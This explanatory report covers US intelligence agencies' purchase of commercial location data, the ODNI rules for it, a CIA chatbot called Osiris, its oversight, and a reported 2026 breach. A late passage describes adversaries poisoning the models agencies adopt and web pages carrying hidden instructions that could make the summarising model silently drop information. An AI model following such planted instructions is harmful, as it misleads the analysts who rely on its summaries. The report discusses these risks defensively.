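Phone location data is the clearest example. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the FBI had obtained 127 days of a robbery suspect's location records from his phone company without a warrant. The Supreme Court ruled that this was a search under the Fourth Amendment, so investigators generally need a warrant, which requires probable cause. The court reasoned that such records reveal not only a person's movements but also their family, political, religious and sexual associations.

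The ruling covers records that the government demands from a phone company. But many phone apps collect location data, which brokers sell to anyone who pays. An agency that buys the data isn't demanding it, and the intelligence agencies' rules count anything "available to the public by subscription or purchase" as public information.

A panel of outside advisers criticised this arrangement in a study that ODNI (2022) commissioned and released in June 2023. They noted that police generally need probable cause to get one person's location history from a phone company, while the same kind of information about millions of Americans is openly for sale. They objected to protecting public information less strictly than other kinds, a policy that made more sense when public information mostly meant newspapers, but they did not argue that buying the data was illegal.

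Sellers often remove names from location data, but this gives little protection. A phone kept at one address overnight and at another during working hours probably belongs to someone who lives at the first and works at the second, and few people share both. The study cites a 2019 New York Times investigation in which reporters obtained more than 50 billion location points from over 12 million phones. Using some public information, they began identifying people within minutes, and they tracked President Trump through a member of his Secret Service detail. The Record reported that Michael Morell, a former CIA deputy director, said of some commercial data that "we'd keep it in a safe" if the agencies had collected it by traditional methods.

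The agencies' main argument for buying data is that their rivals can buy it too. The agencies told the panel that they would be at a significant disadvantage without it. The panel agreed that the data was valuable. The intelligence office at the Department of Homeland Security, for instance, uses a commercial database to avoid mistaking one person for another, which can protect innocent people.

At least one agency has restricted searches of the data it purchased. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in January 2021 that it received phone location data from around the world and moved the US points into a separate database. Staff could search that database only with approval from the agency's lawyers, compliance office and senior leaders. They had approved searches five times in two and a half years.

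### The rules for purchased data

The advisers wanted the agencies to catalogue the data they buy, set common standards for it and define more precisely which data is sensitive. Earlier attempts to trace the data through purchasing records had failed, so the agencies did not fully know what they had.

ODNI published a policy framework in May 2024 (ODNI, 2024). It later replaced the framework with a formal memorandum, *Intelligence Community Policy Framework for Commercially Available Information*, which it amended on 6 February 2025. The memorandum still seems to be in force. The Department of the Air Force (2026) applied it in guidance for the Space Force. However, *Intelligence-community rules for sensitive commercial data* does not confirm, as of September 2026, whether a later policy has superseded it.

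Under the memorandum, purchased data is sensitive if the agency expects it to contain a substantial volume of information that identifies US persons (chiefly citizens and permanent residents). Smaller amounts also qualify if they concern matters such as religion, health or finances, or if they reveal someone's "pattern of life" over time. Months of phone location data from inside the United States would normally qualify. Newspapers, books and public records do not qualify, even if the agency pays for a subscription.

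Before it acquires sensitive data, an agency must establish that it has legal authority and a need for the data, weigh the privacy risks, and consider whether it could use the data with names masked or some records filtered out. The agency's head or a delegate must then approve the purchase, although in urgent cases the agency can buy the data first and complete the procedure afterwards.

The memorandum is less strict about which safeguards agencies must then adopt. It lists possible extra measures, but an agency that decides it needs them has to adopt only "one or more". One measure would require written justification and a senior leader's approval before anyone searches for a known US person. An agency could instead limit the number of people with access, for example, and let those people search without giving a reason.

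A prominent critic in Congress also complained that the 2024 version did not address what kinds of information agencies may or may not obtain, according to CyberScoop's *Top spy official releases principles on intel agency use of info* (2024). Just Security's *Assessing the Intelligence Community's Policy Framework for Commercially Available Information* notes that the special rules cover information that agencies themselves deem sensitive. The memorandum gives criteria, but the phrase "substantial volume" leaves plenty of room for judgment. As a modest check, an agency that treats a dataset as ordinary, knowing that another agency considers it sensitive, has to explain why to ODNI.

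Nixon assured Martin and Manson that the CIA closely follows US privacy laws. This may well be true, but it doesn't address the advisers' complaint that the rules allow so much.

### What a chatbot could change

A hypothetical American woman runs a small import business. A local newspaper names her as a speaker at a protest, a company register gives her firm's address, and property records show that she owns a house nearby. A location dataset contains a phone, with no name attached, that is at the house at night, at the firm during the day, and at a cancer clinic every second Thursday.

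Each of these records reveals little by itself, but together they connect a named woman's politics with her home and probably her health. An analyst could combine them by hand, but would have to think of each source, get access to it and search it. With a chatbot connected to all of them, the analyst could type "What do we know about this importer?" and the software would search the sources and combine the results. It might mention the clinic even though the analyst had no interest in her health.

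A chatbot that only finds passages by their meaning would probably miss the phone, because a table of coordinates does not resemble a question about an importer. Its developers would also have to give it a way to search the location database.

No source shows that anyone has used Osiris to build a profile of a person, or that it contains phone location data. The commercially available data that Bajak mentioned could be little more than paid news services and company registers. The concern is what such a tool could do if an agency connected it to more revealing data.

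In that case, some existing safeguards would be difficult to apply. A rule about searches for known US persons works well when an analyst types a name into a search box. But if the analyst asks which companies are shipping a certain chemical, the software may run a dozen searches of its own, and some could return Americans' records. The Defense Intelligence Agency's solution would still work, because developers can block a chatbot from a separate database until someone approves the search.

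A chatbot could also make abuse easier to detect. If the system keeps every question, an auditor can read in plain English what the analyst wanted, which is more informative than a list of search terms. The CIA has not said whether Osiris keeps such records or who reads them.

### Personal data inside the models

Deleting someone's records from a database doesn't remove what a language model learned from them in training. The effects of any one passage are spread across billions of internal numbers that also encode everything else the model learned. ODNI's John Beieler told Bajak in May 2024 that deleting one piece of information from a language model with a robust guarantee that it was gone "is not a thing that is possible".

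Researchers have tried to solve this with "unlearning", which is further training to suppress particular material, but the results support Beieler's caution. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang et al., 2025) tested methods designed to preserve a model's other abilities. The treated models retained on average 21% of the material they were supposed to forget. Rounding the models' internal numbers, a common way to make them cheaper to run, raised that figure to 83%, because unlearning had changed the numbers so slightly that rounding largely undid it.

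A tool like Osiris could hold personal data in both OSE's article collection and the commercial models it uses. If OSE deletes an article from its collection, the chatbot will no longer find it there, but a model might still repeat part of it if the developer trained the model on the same article. OSE can switch models or filter the answers, but it cannot reliably remove one person's data from a model.

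Training a model on purchased data would be more serious, because the agency itself would be putting the records into the model. The 2022 study lists AI training among the uses of commercial data, but no official has said that OSE trained Osiris on purchased data. The memorandum has no specific rule for trained models. It requires agencies to review periodically whether to keep sensitive data, but an agency could delete a dataset after such a review and keep using a model trained on it.

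### Who can check the tool

Most oversight of Osiris would take place inside the government. The basic rules come from Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan issued in 1981. The order allows intelligence agencies to collect, keep and share information about US persons only under procedures that the attorney general has approved. The CIA published its revised procedures in January 2017, but the public cannot see how well staff follow them.

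The other agencies have their own procedures, which complicates the use of a shared tool. By law, the CIA has no police powers or internal security role, whereas the FBI investigates crime inside the United States. Analysts at the two agencies could therefore ask Osiris the same question about an American under different rules. ODNI's memorandum sets a minimum standard for sensitive purchased data, but an agency that receives such data from another does not have to apply the same safeguards.

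The CIA's inspector general can audit the tool and investigate complaints about it. The president appoints the inspector general and the Senate confirms the choice, which gives the office some independence from the agency's leaders. The CIA director can stop an inquiry to protect vital national security interests, but must explain why to the congressional intelligence committees within seven days. Most of the office's reports are classified, and it does not appear to have published one on Osiris. The office has authority only over the CIA, so the Justice Department's inspector general would deal with misuse at the FBI.

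The House and Senate intelligence committees have the broadest oversight power, since they can question officials in secret and influence the agencies' budgets. The law requires the agencies to keep them "fully and currently informed". ODNI's memorandum also requires an annual report to Congress on sensitive purchased data and a public report every two years. If the two years run from the memorandum's date, the first public report would be due around the end of 2026. The reports would describe what data the agencies bought and how they protected it, but might not mention the tools used to search it.

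The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency with five seats, is the body most likely to inform the public about Osiris. In February 2022 the CIA released recommendations from the board's staff about one of the agency's data collections. When an analyst searched that collection for information on a US person, a pop-up message reminded them that the search needed a foreign-intelligence purpose. The analyst did not have to write the purpose down, so an auditor would have had little evidence for identifying improper searches.

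President Trump removed the three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board in January 2025. That left one member, too few for the board to open new inquiries or issue reports as a body. Even a full board could examine only part of what Osiris does, because its mandate concerns counterterrorism. Questions about Chinese shipping or Russian politics would mostly fall outside that mandate.

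In October 2024 President Biden issued a memorandum on AI in national security, with a framework that barred agencies from using AI to track people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights and required an annual inventory of high-impact uses. In January 2025 Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI and had officials review the actions taken under it, including this memorandum, so the framework may no longer bind the CIA. Osiris might not have counted as a high-impact use anyway, since it summarises foreign news.

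William Hartung of the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours a more restrained US foreign policy, told Bajak that intelligence agencies must assess AI carefully for potential abuse, warning that it could otherwise lead to unlawful surveillance or more civilian deaths in conflicts. He also placed AI in a long line of "miracle weapons" that did not perform as promised, from the electronic battlefield in Vietnam to the Star Wars missile defence programme of the 1980s. A summarising tool has a far more modest purpose than a missile shield, and it can be useful without being revolutionary. The warning about surveillance applies more directly to Osiris, because outsiders cannot see the searches and depend on the inspectors and committees to find any misuse.

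### The breach of November 2026

On 24 November 2026 The New York Times reported that hackers had broken into an unclassified system that the CIA and other agencies use to analyse open-source intelligence. The article also appeared in The Straits Times as *US spy agencies suffer breach of some unclassified information* (2026).

The CIA declined to comment to the Times, but an unnamed CIA official told the Washington Examiner that there had been "a disruption to an unclassified network", that no classified systems were affected and that the agency had resolved the issue. Inquisitr's *CIA suffers cyberattack that exposed unclassified data, AP reports* (2026) includes that statement and one from an ODNI official, who said there had been no disruption to critical capabilities or classified systems. Neither official said what the hackers had accessed.

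The other details come from anonymous sources. The Times's sources said the breach had exposed some unclassified information, though it was not clear what. Two of them said it had also affected ODNI and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images and maps. A source told Starks that the exposure was limited and that no other systems were at risk. *An unclassified CIA system was breached in a cyberattack, AP source says* (Cooper, 2026) also cites a source who said the breach involved no classified information. These accounts agree, but some of the outlets may have spoken to the same people.

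Investigators do not know who was responsible. Two of the Times's sources said early signs pointed to China, which routinely denies such accusations. One sign was the hackers' reported use of Artex, an AI hacking tool that a Chinese engineer released earlier in 2026. However, Artex was publicly available, so its use is weak evidence of who the hackers were.

None of these reports names the system, and no later report identifying it had surfaced by early December. The description would fit Osiris, but also other software, including the shared data store that OSE ran for the agencies. The breach shows that hackers can reach systems of this kind, but it does not establish whether they reached Osiris.

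Hackers have also targeted other unclassified systems. In July 2025 the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs US spy satellites, confirmed an incident on a website where companies submit proposals. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the hackers sought companies' intellectual property and personal information connected with several CIA programmes.

### Why the questions can be secret when the answers are not

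A record of who read a public article, and why, can be much more valuable to an intruder than the article itself. Ben Bernstein of the security company Huntress told Starks that seeing what analysts search for gives an adversary "a solid look at U.S. intelligence priorities and blind spots". He added that open-source systems are hard to secure because they have to stay connected to the public internet.

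If a foreign intelligence service obtained a month of analysts' questions to Osiris and found thirty about a shipping company owned by a deputy minister's brother, it would learn that the company interested the Americans, and perhaps that they did not yet know who financed it. The service could warn the brother or plant a misleading story for the analysts to find. If nobody had asked about a second company that the service used for smuggling, it might conclude that this one was safe.

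Analysts can reveal more in questions to a chatbot than in ordinary searches. An analyst may type only a company's name into a search engine, but with a chatbot, the analyst is more likely to explain the problem, mention a theory and correct the first answer. A series of questions can also show how the analyst's thinking developed. If the analyst includes a detail from a classified report, the unclassified system then holds that detail.

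Companies that supply a tool's data or model may also be able to see users' questions. ODNI's memorandum tells agencies to consider whether a data vendor could access or reuse their search terms. A model supplier could pose a similar risk if it ran the model on its own computers, and what it could see and keep would depend on the contract. The CIA has not disclosed its suppliers or where the models run, so outsiders cannot judge how well it has protected the questions.

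Hackers could also attack the models themselves. Bajak reported that the White House was concerned about adversaries "poisoning" models that US agencies adopt, by tampering with the models or their training data to make them misbehave. A tool that reads the open web can also encounter web pages containing hidden instructions. If the model follows them, it might leave something out of a summary, and an analyst who did not read the page would be unlikely to notice.

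Protecting analysts' questions can conflict with overseeing their work. An inspector checking whether anyone looked up an American without good reason needs a detailed record of the questions, ideally going back years, but a thief would want that record too. Deleting it after a few days would limit the damage from a breach but destroy the evidence of misuse. An agency can reduce the conflict by moving old records to a separate system that few people can open, though that system also needs protection.
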